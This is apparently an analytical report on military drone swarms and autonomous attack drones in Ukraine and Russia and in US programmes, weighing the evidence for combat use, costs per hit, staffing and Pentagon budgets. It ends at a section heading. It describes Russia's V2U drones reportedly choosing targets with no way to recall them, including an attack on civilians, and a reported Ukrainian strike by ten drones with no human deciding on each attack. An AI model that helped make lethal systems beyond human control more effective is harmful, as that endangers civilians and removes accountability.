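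Shield AI and L3Harris flew a different system the following month, according to Singsit's *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight* (2026). Chip.pl's *Wyjątkowe możliwości prowadzenia wojny. Drony zrobiły coś, czego nikt się nie spodziewał* (2026) reports that the leading drones detected unknown radio emissions and shared the data, and that software then steered later drones around the danger. Avoiding a jammer is useful, but the test did not show whether a supervisor could keep control of drones that had to fly through jamming.

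The Chinese developers of the 200-drone system have tested it amid radio interference, according to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*. A researcher told state television that the drones could still plan routes and search an area together. This supports the claim that the drones can operate autonomously under interference, but not that a single soldier can still control them.

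Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, has tested groups of up to 25 drones, but The Straits Times does not report whether anyone jammed them. The newspaper reported in March 2026 that some Ukrainian analysts thought mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because mesh networks are hard to scale up. In 24 Kanal's *Рои дронов в небе над Украиной*, Yurii Humenchuk, head of the Ukrainian defence company Trident Group, estimates that fully autonomous swarms are three to five years away. He points out that a mesh only carries messages, so the drones also need software that can divide up roles without an operator.

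Northrop Grumman ran 174 vehicles on a mesh in 2021, but that does not show these forecasts are too cautious. The training town was only about 305 metres across, so the radios were close together, and a specialist from the radio supplier was there to help. A group spread over several kilometres of front line needs longer links or more relays, and it has to replace relays as the enemy destroys them. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) also argues that coordinating three, eight or even 25 drones in combat is still far from operating hundreds.

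Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, said mass deployment of swarms was possible "in the coming years", according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). But Yaroslav Azhniuk, who heads the drone autonomy company The Fourth Law, called swarms "completely overrated" and wants to develop fully autonomous weapons that can operate in large numbers instead. Drones that can complete a mission alone would put less traffic on the network.

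## Drone groups used in combat so far

Ukrainian units use small drone groups in combat. The best-described groups have three to five drones per operator, far fewer than the 174 vehicles in the OFFSET trial. Most of the figures come from the Ukrainian government or from companies that sell the software.

The Straits Times reports that Israeli forces were the first to use a drone swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021, to find Hamas teams firing rockets. It is unclear how the drones communicated, so they may have divided the work among themselves or just flown at the same time.

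According to CSIS, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people steered remotely. Militarnyi complains that people routinely describe Russia's mass attacks with long-range Shahed drones as swarms.

In March 2026, Russian military commentators described the largest Ukrainian attack that anyone has linked to swarms, with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow stretch of front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role but doesn't say how many pilots took part.

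### Swarmer's scout and bombers

Swarmer, a Nasdaq-listed company, makes software for other manufacturers' drones. In its best-described combat use, one operator controlled three drones. The operator used a scout drone to look for a target, and two bombers then attacked it automatically.

Alex Fink, who runs the company's American side, told the news agency AFP that the software can be used in two ways, according to blue News. In both, the software sends several drones to an area by itself. In the first, pilots then carry out the attacks by hand, so the software saves them time only on the flight out. In the second, operators choose the targets and the drones attack them without further steering. Fink said the technology could not yet be trusted to judge whether a target was worth attacking, and that people should keep that decision.

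Swarmer says its software has been used in combat since April 2024, but The Straits Times reports that the three-drone group first succeeded in September 2025. Both dates could be right if units first used the software on single drones, or if earlier group missions failed.

In a call transcribed in MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), Fink told investors that nearly 50 military units had used the software on more than 100,000 combat missions, which would be about 130 a day. Fink did not say how many of them involved more than one drone, or more than one drone per operator.

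Some of those missions may have involved no autonomy. The basic version of the software encrypts messages, passes them between drones and streams video to several viewers, but the pilot still does the flying. Only the full version, which is more expensive, adds autonomy. The Ukrainian manufacturer Meta Bureau ordered about 16,000 licences in May 2026, but chose the full version for only some of its drones.

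The total also no longer shows how fast the number of missions is growing. Swarmer reported more than 100,000 missions in a filing before it joined the stock exchange, according to Razom UA's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq*. Fink repeated the figure in May, and Swarmer (2026) used it again in November. Either the company has not updated its count or it has added few missions since.

Swarmer's revenue is surprisingly small for software used in so many combat missions. It fell to $20,325 in the first quarter of 2026 from $110,704 a year earlier, mainly because revenue from its largest Ukrainian customer had run out. Fink told investors that revenue lags behind use because it depends on when customers deploy and activate the software. Some units may also have paid earlier or received it free. Still, the accounts offer little evidence that Ukraine's forces were buying it on a large scale.

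Swarmer also says that real deployments have involved more than ten drones, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. The outlet adds that The Wall Street Journal confirmed the system's use at the front, but this does not confirm the size of the group. It is also unclear whether one person controlled all the drones. The company has tested up to 25 at once and is aiming for 100.

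### Bombers and cargo drones

Drone groups can save pilots a lot of time without being swarms. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, lets one pilot run up to five heavy bombers, Euromaidan Press reports. Targets can be 35 to 60 km from the launch site, and the flight takes more than 25 minutes each way. Software plans the routes, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike. Without the software, a mass raid needs a pilot for every drone.

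The fan-out formula shows why this works. If a bomber flies alone for 50 minutes in total and needs the pilot for five, it takes up one-eleventh of the pilot's time, so in theory one pilot could handle 11 bombers. A pilot can comfortably handle five if they reach their targets one after another. If all five arrived together, the last would wait 20 minutes within range of enemy fire.

The cargo system that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described in November 2026 relies on the same idea, with manual control only in the final minutes. The operator marks an area on a map, and the drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite navigation. The 108th Separate Assault Battalion, known as the "Da Vinci Wolves", was one of the first units to use the system regularly. The ministry says the battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month.

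A doubling is plausible if a shortage of pilots' time had limited the battalion's deliveries. If each delivery took ten minutes of a pilot's time instead of 30, the same pilot could make up to three times as many. But the ministry does not say how many deliveries the battalion made before or after, how many drones flew in each group, or whether the battalion also received more drones and pilots. Better weather or a change in the fighting could also have affected a single month's results.

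The ministry also overstates how well the drones resist jamming. It calls them invulnerable to electronic warfare, but says they keep their bearings "thanks to secure communications", so they still depend on a radio link that an enemy can try to jam.

Delivering cargo is easier for a drone group than attacking, because the operator knows the destination before take-off and nobody has to decide whether the people there are soldiers. The ministry's result is good news for supply units, but it is weak evidence of how well drone groups would carry out attacks.

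### Pasika and Nemyx

Sine Engineering's Pasika ("apiary" in Ukrainian) plans routes for a group of FPV drones and flies them to a set area, where they circle and stay in radio contact with one another. The operator then identifies targets and tells the drones to strike.

Keeping drones in the air shortens the time between seeing a target and hitting it. This may explain why an operator in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, call sign "Samosud", found Pasika so effective against fast massed assaults, but the operator did not say how many drones flew together or how many assaults they stopped. Circling drains the batteries, so a small drone cannot wait long. Because the operator still picks each target, drones could be left waiting for decisions during a large assault.

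Nemyx, made by the American company Auterion, allows more coordination between drones. The operator selects the targets. The group is a swarm because the drones exchange messages to attack those targets in order of priority, and if one drone is lost, another takes over its target.

The public evidence for Nemyx comes from tests, such as the Pentagon's January 2026 demonstration with four drones. The Straits Times says only that the software "may already be in use in Ukraine". Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of Skynode kits, the hardware Nemyx runs on. That number does not show how many drones have flown as a swarm, because the kits also help single drones navigate and lock on to targets.

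The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026) that the state corporation Rostec has tested a similar system, in which one operator can control up to ten Supercam drones. The first drone to detect a target sends the target's details to the others, and they all strike at once. Software on the drones can also set the order of attack and choose one drone to check the damage. The article mentions no combat use.

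The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarm control since 2021, including a plan for one large drone to manage up to ten small ones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) found no public evidence that anyone had fielded the technology, and members of the Ukrainian military could not confirm its use.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the best-documented case of a drone that appears to choose its own targets in combat. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and has a range of 40 to 60 km, or more than 100 km with a petrol engine. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian specialists who took apart drones their forces had intercepted.

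Drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, so an operator may have been able to contact them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could steer them or call off their attacks after launch.

The V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer designed to run AI software. It reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely available program that detects objects in images, to find vehicles, infrastructure and people. This suggests that the drone selects targets, because a drone sent to fixed coordinates would have little use for such equipment. The missing modem alone does not prove it, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need a modem either. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

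Bondar is less certain about how the drones cooperate. They fly in groups of six or seven at different heights, which lets their cameras see one another. If air defences hit one, the others take evasive action and regroup. Each drone has distinctive markings on its wings, which may help the others recognise it. Bondar says this interpretation is inferred from images and cannot be confirmed. The more specific claim that the colours set the order of attack is therefore also uncertain.

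In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar treats this as evidence that the group chose its own target. But the attack happened before Ukraine intercepted the modem-equipped drones in June and July, so an operator could have redirected the group. The drones without modems are stronger evidence of autonomy, although they show less about what the software does in an attack.

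Bondar also writes that Russia has continued to develop and use the V2U despite civilian casualties, but gives no casualty figure. It is unclear whether the software mistook civilians for soldiers or had no instruction to avoid them. In either case, nobody could intervene if the drone had no modem.

### The reported Ukrainian strike with ten drones

Ukraine may have let drones choose their own targets earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (August 2026) describes a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding on each attack.

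New Scientist first published the story on 10 June 2026, two months before that article, according to the date on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) names the reporter as Matthew Sparkes. New Scientist's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The later accounts rely on the same source, so they do not independently confirm the story.

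According to Kokhanovskyy's account in the Ukrainian outlet Glavnoe, the quadcopters flew by themselves to a section of the front three to five kilometres away, then switched to searching for targets and attacking whatever they found. They had no radio link and sent back no video. Operators later inspected the area with other drones, and Kokhanovskyy says the targets hit included "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

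Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test, and Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. The later inspection is also limited evidence, because it could show what had been hit but not which weapon was responsible. Artillery or piloted drones, both common on the front line, might have caused some of the damage. Small Wars Journal reported in June that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, but in August it more cautiously presented them as a claim.

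Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to make Ukrainian drones sound advanced. But the story is awkward for Ukraine, which bans fully autonomous attacks on people, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials had been discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rule. The technology is plausible, since a cheap drone can carry a small computer running an object detector, but that does not show that this test took place as described.

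Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. An academic mentioned by Tom's Hardware concluded that the test must have shown that drones work better with people in the loop. That is possible, because two soldiers and a truck are a modest result for ten drones. But the ban on such attacks could also explain why nobody repeated the test.

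In this account, people chose the area and launched the ten drones, then had no control over them. Even if the account is accurate, it does not show one person controlling ten drones. It may not show a swarm either, because the description would fit equally well if each drone had simply attacked whatever it found.

### The Ukrainian debate

Many Ukrainian officers expect swarms to become important. Deputy commander-in-chief Andrii Lebedenko told AFP that the main aim was to save soldiers' lives. Lebedenko expects mass use to be possible within years, but said existing projects were "not yet large-scale". An officer of the 412th brigade with the call sign "Colt" said the military had long waited for swarms and the only question was when they would arrive.

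Progress has been slower than some public statements suggested. In February 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that a dozen companies were working on swarms and that the first should enter service by the end of the year. Swarmer's three-drone group arguably met that deadline. But in May 2026, Danylo Tsvok, director of the defence ministry's AI centre, said that swarms were still being tested. Fink had told investors about the 100,000 combat missions only days earlier. Tsvok probably meant something more advanced than the software used on most of those missions.

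Yaroslav Azhniuk, the head of The Fourth Law, called swarms overrated and thinks they attract attention because they make a good science fiction story. He sees them as only one option within a much larger development. He thinks the priority should be "massively scalable autonomy", meaning huge numbers of drones that can each fly, find targets and attack without a pilot.

Drones that cannot navigate or recognise a tank gain little from exchanging messages with each other. Once each drone can complete the mission alone, a force can add more drones without adding pilots.

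However, drones that never communicate waste some of their attacks. If ten drones each choose at random among ten tanks, some will pick the same tank, leaving between three and four tanks unattacked on average. Even a simple swarm can prevent this by giving each drone a different target. A force with plenty of cheap drones might prefer to send more, since 20 drones choosing at random would leave only about one tank unattacked on average.

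The two companies' positions match their products. Swarmer sells software that coordinates groups of drones, and The Fourth Law sells modules that make individual drones more autonomous. They also disagree about human control, because Azhniuk's plan depends on drones that find and attack targets by themselves and Fink wants people to keep choosing the targets.

### From five drones to hundreds

Swarmer promises that one operator will control "dozens or hundreds" of machines, according to Razom UA. The largest group used in combat for which the single operator's role has been clearly described is five bombers, flown by Lasar's Group. Swarmer claims a group of more than ten drones but has not described what the operator did. The V2U groups and the ten drones in Kokhanovskyy's account are also larger than five, but they are examples of drones acting without a supervisor.

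Armed forces may have used larger groups in secret, since Tsvok said there was a lot Ukraine could not yet reveal. But a group of 100 would be 20 times as large as the one best described in public evidence.

The methods that work for five drones will not be enough for 100. Lasar's Group saves time on the flights out and back, but the pilot still lines up every strike. At five minutes each, 100 strikes would take one pilot more than eight hours.

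## What uncrewed forces cost compared with crewed ones

Drones that cost $500 each are an expensive way to hit targets if most of them miss. Each hit also carries a share of the cost of crews, launchers, radio links, software, maintenance and training.

### What one hit costs

An attack drone costs $300 to $500, according to Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military (Focus.ua, *Менше 1000 доларів*).

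The table combines the top of Brovdi's range with Andrii Chulyk's estimates for guided and swarm drones. The hit rates are the midpoints of CSIS's estimates with and without automatic guidance, assuming the swarm drone hits as often as the guided one. The last column adds an invented $150 per launch to cover everything except the drone. The results are illustrations, not records of real missions.

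| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Drones only, per hit | With $150 per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand to the target | $500 | 15% | 6.7 | $3,300 | $4,300 |
| Guides itself at the end | $700 | 75% | 1.3 | $930 | $1,130 |
| Works as part of a swarm | $2,500 | 75% | 1.3 | $3,300 | $3,500 |

The guided drone costs 40% more than the basic one, but each hit costs about 70% less. Guidance would pay for itself even if CSIS's hit rates are much too optimistic, because a $700 drone has to hit only 21% of the time to match the cost per hit of a $500 drone that hits 15% of the time.

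A hit does not always destroy the target. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces often expect self-navigating drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. If a tank takes three hits to destroy, destroying it costs three times the figure in the table.

The extra $150 per launch adds $1,000 to the cost of a hit for the drone flown by hand, but only $200 for the guided one, because the crew prepares far fewer drones per hit. Guidance also shortens training. CSIS reports that people can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while Drake puts ordinary training at three to four weeks.

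The US Army expects to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). That is about $2,900 each, six to ten times Brovdi's price, although the total may cover more than the aircraft. Raising the hit rate saves more money per hit when drones are more expensive. At the Army's price, the drones alone would cost almost $20,000 per hit at a 15% hit rate and about $3,900 at 75%.

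Reusable drones can cost much more to buy than expendable ones and still be cheaper to use. If a $10,000 bomber drone has a one-in-20 chance of being lost on each flight, the expected loss is $500 per flight, the same as using up a $500 expendable drone. A RAND study found that reusable drones have a substantial cost advantage if a war requires more than a few flights. Expendable drones make sense when losses stay high or recovery is expensive.

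### What Ukraine's figures count

The Unmanned Systems Forces flew 435,700 strike missions and hit 188,145 targets from September to November 2026, according to UNIAN. Brovdi put the average cost of killing or wounding one Russian soldier at $1,050. LB.ua's *Сили безпілотних систем уразили майже 188 тисяч цілей* (2026) gives monthly figures of $1,212, $1,148 and $859.

These figures come from one side in a war. Brovdi says Delta, the Ukrainian military's digital battlefield system, has verified all the results, and it normally requires video of a hit. But crews have an incentive to report as many hits as they can, because they earn points for filmed hits and can exchange them for drones, according to Ma's *Ukraine uses business principles to maximize Russia’s casualties and economic costs* (2026).

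The totals average 2.3 strike missions per target, so about 43% of missions succeeded if each struck no more than one target. *Madyar sums up 100 days leading Unmanned Systems Forces* gives 197,710 strike missions and 76,859 targets for Brovdi's first 100 days in command, in 2025, which implies 39%. Both rates are well above CSIS's 10 to 20% for drones without guidance. Better guidance may explain part of the difference. The 43% cannot simply replace the hit rate in the table, because a bomber can strike several targets on one mission and a mission may use more than one drone.

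The dollar figure appears to cover little besides drones. In May, when the figure was $882, Brovdi described it as spending on drones relative to confirmed casualties. In Mazurenko's *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (2026), Brovdi gives the cost "in matériel". He does not mention wages, training, vehicles or radio links in either description.

A rough check supports this reading. At $1,050 each, the autumn's 50,289 casualties cost $52.8 million, or $121 for each of the 435,700 strike missions, which is less than the price of a single drone. But soldiers made up 27% of the targets. Divided among 27% of the missions, the total is about $450 per mission, which is within Brovdi's price range for one drone. The $1,050 figure therefore probably covers the drones that crews sent against soldiers, but not those they sent against vehicles and buildings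 or the 274,850 reconnaissance missions that helped find the targets.

The Ukrainian defence ministry's *Mission Control data* puts the cost of one Russian casualty at $3,032 in June 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026) reports that Brovdi gave a much lower average that month, $918 over the previous year.

The ministry's figure covers all of Ukraine's forces, and Brovdi's units account for roughly a third of the casualties. If both figures are right, the other units spend about $4,000 per casualty, more than four times as much as Brovdi's. Some of them may use more expensive weapons or miss more often, but the two figures probably also include different costs. The ministry's software logs the price of the weapons used in each strike, according to Dnes.bg's *$3032 за руски войник срещу $1487 за инфраструктура*, so even the higher figure seems to leave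 out the cost of the crews.

Some estimates are higher because they count only deaths. Dnes.bg reports that Ukrainian troops said in 2024 that they spent about $20,000 on drones to kill one soldier. Maksym Golubok, chief of staff of Ukraine's Charter Brigade, put the figure at up to $5,000, according to dev.ua. In Brovdi's first 100 days, deaths made up 58% of the casualties his units reported. If that share still holds, $1,050 per casualty is about $1,800 per death.

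Claims about the return on this spending differ even more. Brovdi told the BBC that each dollar spent on drones costs Russia about $100, according to Delo.ua's *Силы беспилотных систем ВСУ ежемесячно наносят ущерб армии окупантов на $4 млрд*. The ministry puts the figure at nearly $5. They value a soldier similarly, Brovdi at $56,200 and the ministry at about $65,000, so that cannot explain the gap. At Brovdi's value, the 10,581 casualties his units reported for April would account for about $600 million of the $4 billion in monthly damage he claims. Most of the rest must come from equipment and buildings, so his ratio depends heavily on the values he assigns to them.

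None of these figures measures the savings from group control, because they do not show how many drones each pilot ran. They support the narrower claim that Ukraine's drones inflict losses cheaply, but they do not include the cost of inflicting the same losses with artillery, infantry or crewed aircraft.

### Large drones and crewed aircraft

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compares the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large drone the Air Force uses for surveillance, with the Navy's crewed P-8 patrol plane. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) gives the main figures.

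| | RQ-4 drone | P-8 crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $239 million | $307 million |
| Recurring cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Aircraft destroyed per million flying hours | 23 | 0 |

The drone's recurring costs per flying hour, which exclude the purchase price, are 38% lower than the crewed aircraft's. When the Congressional Budget Office included the purchase price, the difference fell to 17%, even though the drone is cheaper to buy.

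Aircraft losses offset roughly half of what the RQ-4 saves in recurring costs. From 1994 to 2019, the fleet lost 23 aircraft per million flight hours. At $239 million per aircraft, that comes to about $5,500 per flight hour, compared with savings of $11,200. Accidents became less frequent over that period, so a newer drone might be lost less often. Losses could be much higher in combat. According to Aeronautics Magazine, the Congressional Research Service counted 42 US aircraft of nine types, including drones, lost or damaged in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

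Cost per flight hour also doesn't reflect what each aircraft can do. The P-8 can hunt submarines and carry weapons, while the RQ-4 only gathers information. The comparison is fair for missions that need only a camera or radar in the air for a long time, but the RQ-4's lower hourly cost is irrelevant if the mission needs a torpedo.

Surveillance drones cost less to staff and operate than crewed aircraft, both per aircraft and per flying hour, even with their large ground crews, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*. But commanders wanted so much more surveillance that the armed forces never cut their total staff.

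CBO found that surveillance drones fly about twice as many hours a year as crewed aircraft. If a drone costs 17% less per hour but flies twice as many hours, it costs 66% more per year. That may be a good bargain for twice the surveillance, but it doesn't help a government that wants to cut its annual spending.

### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force plans to buy thousands of drones to fly alongside its crewed fighters, under a programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In *CCA Sticker Shock* (2025), the defence budget analyst Travis Sharp criticises officials and researchers for comparing only purchase prices. The purchase price is only part of what the Air Force will spend on the drones, and the full cost was not yet known to the Air Force when Sharp wrote.

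The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would provide $704 million for five more F-35As, or about $141 million each. If an uncrewed wingman cost $30 million, a figure used here only for illustration, two of them would add $60 million to the cost of one fighter. They would have to increase what that fighter can achieve by about 43% to match the value of spending the same money on more fighters.

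Uncrewed wingmen save money only if the Air Force buys fewer fighters. If it buys the same number and adds two wingmen to each, its force is stronger but costs more. Someone in the fighter also has to supervise the wingmen while flying or fighting, which may make the fighter less effective.

The clearest potential saving is in training. Crewed aircraft have to fly in peacetime to keep their pilots in practice, but the software that flies uncrewed aircraft doesn't need practice. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, estimated how many crewed fighters the US Navy would need for ten carrier air wings, including 240 for the wings themselves and 89 for training squadrons. Its figures imply that the training aircraft would account for about 22% of all flying hours.

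The Navy could save many, but not all, of those hours with uncrewed aircraft. Supervisors can practise in simulators, but ground crews still have to launch, recover and repair real aircraft. Pilots who will fight alongside wingmen also need some practice with them in the air.

### What group control saves

How much staff group control saves depends on how many people a force still needs to load, launch and repair the machines:

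people per drone = support staff per drone + 1 / drones per operator

The table applies this formula to two cases. In the first, each drone needs its own engineer, as in the FPV teams that Bondar and Mande describe. In the second, about 12 people support 174 vehicles, as in Northrop Grumman's trial at Fort Campbell.

| Drones per operator | People per drone, one engineer each | People per drone, Fort Campbell support team |
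|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.08 |

If every drone needs an engineer, going from one drone per operator to five cuts the staff by 40%, and going from five to 100 cuts the remaining staff by only 16%. With the smaller support team, that second step cuts the staff by about 70%. A force therefore gains little from giving one person hundreds of machines until it has also automated most of the loading and launching.

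The Fort Campbell case also understates how many support staff a war would require, because its vehicles carried no explosives and its support team did not work under fire. An armed force fighting for months would need more people to repair machines and bring in new ones.

The savings from sharing crew members depend on wages. Five four-person FPV teams could shrink from 20 people to 16 by sharing one pilot, or to eight by also sharing a commander and a sensor watcher. If the teams launch 25 drones a day in total and each person costs $100 a day, the saving per launch is $16 with 16 people or $48 with eight. If each person costs $1,000 a day, which might be realistic for a rich country fighting overseas, the saving is $160 or $480.

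These savings would not cover the price of a $2,500 swarm drone, which costs $1,800 more than the $700 drone that guides itself at the end of its flight. To be worth the extra money, the swarm drone would have to do something the cheaper one cannot, such as find hidden targets or get through jamming that stops piloted drones. Group control could still save money if it came as cheap software for the $700 drone.

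Expensive radios make more sense on drones that come back. An $8,000 mesh radio adds its full price to the cost of a one-way attack, but only $400 per flight on a bomber that survives 20 flights on average. This may be one reason the clearest Ukrainian examples of group control involve reusable bombers and the cargo drones that doubled one battalion's deliveries.

Software also costs money to develop, but the cost per drone falls as a force buys more drones. The $100 million that the Pentagon set aside for its orchestrator prize would add $10,000 to the cost of each drone in a fleet of 10,000, or about $290 to each of the 340,000 drones the Army plans to buy. These figures exclude spending on integration, updates and protection against hackers.

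Ukraine is short of soldiers, so saving people may matter more to it than saving money. The 20 people in the example would score about four hits a day from their 25 launches at a 15% hit rate, or one hit for every five people. At a 75% hit rate they would score about 19, or nearly one each. Giving all the drones to one pilot would raise that to 1.2 hits per person, and cutting the staff to eight would raise it to 2.3. Better guidance therefore multiplies hits per person by five, and group control then multiplies them by up to 2.5.

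### What the opponent spends

A cheap drone can impose large costs on a defender even if it misses or the defender shoots it down. Russia's long-range Shahed drones cost about $35,000 each and hit their targets less than 10% of the time, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*. Each hit therefore costs more than $350,000, which is still far less than the price of a cruise missile. RBC-Ukraine valued 34 cruise missiles from one Russian raid in December 2025 at about $254 million, or $7.5 million each. Cruise missiles carry much larger warheads, so one missile hit may do as much damage as several drone hits, but probably not as much as the 20 or so that the same money could buy at $350,000 each.

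Exchange ratios can look even better when the target is expensive. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at CSIS, told Task & Purpose that Iran had used $100,000 drones to destroy radars worth millions of dollars. That comparison leaves out the cost of any drones that failed.

The comparable figure for the defender is the cost per interception, which is the interceptor's price divided by its chance of success. If a missile costs $1 million and hits 90% of the time (both figures are invented), each interception costs about $1.1 million, or about 32 times the price of a Shahed. Cheap interceptor drones are an obvious response to cheap attack drones because one that costs $3,500 could miss nine times out of ten and still cost no more per interception than the drone it destroys.

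Firing a missile that costs more than the drone it destroys can still be worthwhile. If a drone has a 50% chance of causing $10 million of damage to a power station, stopping it is worth $5 million. The number of missiles available is often a tighter limit than their cost. A missile fired at a drone can't be used against a ballistic missile, which an interceptor drone cannot stop. In late November 2026, Ukraine's government was pressing partners to deliver military aid they had promised, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was waiting for a report on when interceptor missiles would arrive, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

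From 22 to 28 November, Ukraine shot down or jammed nearly 1,600 of more than 1,900 Russian drones, or about 83%, according to its General Staff. The rate was 77.4% for jet-powered Shaheds, which are faster, and 91% for the other types, which include decoys.

Of the 1,126 jet-powered drones, 255 got through, as did roughly 70 of the others. The jets made up 60% of the drones launched but nearly 80% of those that got through. Each jet was about two and a half times as likely to get through as one of the other drones, so if both types do the same damage, Russia gains from using jets as long as they cost less than two and a half times as much. Decoys complicate the comparison because they can serve Russia's purpose by making Ukraine waste interceptors on them.

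When most drones are intercepted, even a small rise in the interception rate can greatly increase the attacker's costs. If the rate rises from 80% to 90%, half as many drones get through, so the attacker has to launch twice as many to cause the same damage. At $35,000 per drone, the average cost of getting one through rises from $175,000 to $350,000. Faster drones lower this cost and better interceptors raise it, so an exchange ratio measured one month may not hold the next.

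A defender also has to pay to protect places that nobody attacks. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that equipping one US base against small drones would cost $74 million, plus $5 million a year for support. The equipment would last four to five years, so the total is about $20–24 million a year. For $20 million, an opponent could buy 40,000 drones at $500 each. Protecting 100 bases would cost $7.4 billion initially and $500 million a year after that, not counting any extra staff.

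None of these exchange ratios depends on group control. Group control might help the defence, though, because an attack by hundreds of drones would otherwise require many interceptor pilots at once.

### The $54 billion request

In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. The Pentagon requested $500 million for it for fiscal year 2025. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since absorbed Replicator, Task & Purpose reports. The group received $225.9 million for 2026, and the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for 2027, about 237 times as much. The group would have up to five years to spend that money.

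Less than a third of the Pentagon's request would buy drones and other uncrewed systems. Military Times lists $16.9 billion for buying them, $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", which means supplying forces under attack. Another $4.5 billion would go to software and technology for machines that work together, and $4.3 billion to organisation and staff. Even if the defences are excluded, buying uncrewed systems accounts for only 43% of the remaining money. The request therefore supports the point that a drone's price is a poor guide to the cost of a drone force.

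The Pentagon wanted Congress to approve the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending bills by a simple majority. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation. Military Times described this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists the $53.6 billion as part of the same $350 billion reconciliation request. The two figures probably refer to the same money, so adding them would count it twice.

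Both appropriations committees offered far less through the regular budget. The House committee approved $1 billion for the group and called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In November the Senate committee's draft provided an additional $3 billion, about 6% of the request. The $3 billion is part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, compared with $32 billion for missile interceptors in the same draft.

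Hegseth calls the $50 billion a one-time investment. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that new weapons need steady annual funding. It says that almost a year after Congress approved an earlier round of reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The committee has the stronger argument on running costs, because a drone force needs replacement machines, spare parts, software updates and trained staff every year. A single large payment could build factories, but they would stand idle if orders then stopped. To avoid this, the Pentagon plans to spend heavily at first and then keep production lines open at a lower rate.

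By December the reconciliation plan was very unlikely to succeed. The House had passed a budget resolution with only $60 billion for defence, mostly for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". On 5 December, White House budget director Russell Vought said that the administration was not considering reconciliation for the following year and would look for "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

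Congress had not yet passed a final defence budget for 2027. Temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December, and Democrats were to take control of both chambers in January, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The group could still receive more than the committees offered, but neither bill included anything close to $54 billion.

ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon would consider giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones if Congress refuses the money. That would test whether uncrewed forces can replace crewed ones at a lower cost. The Senate draft instead adds $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35s, more than it adds for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

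## Safety of soldiers, operators and civilians

A drone force that saves no money could still be worth having if it saves the lives of soldiers or civilians.

### Robots in place of infantry

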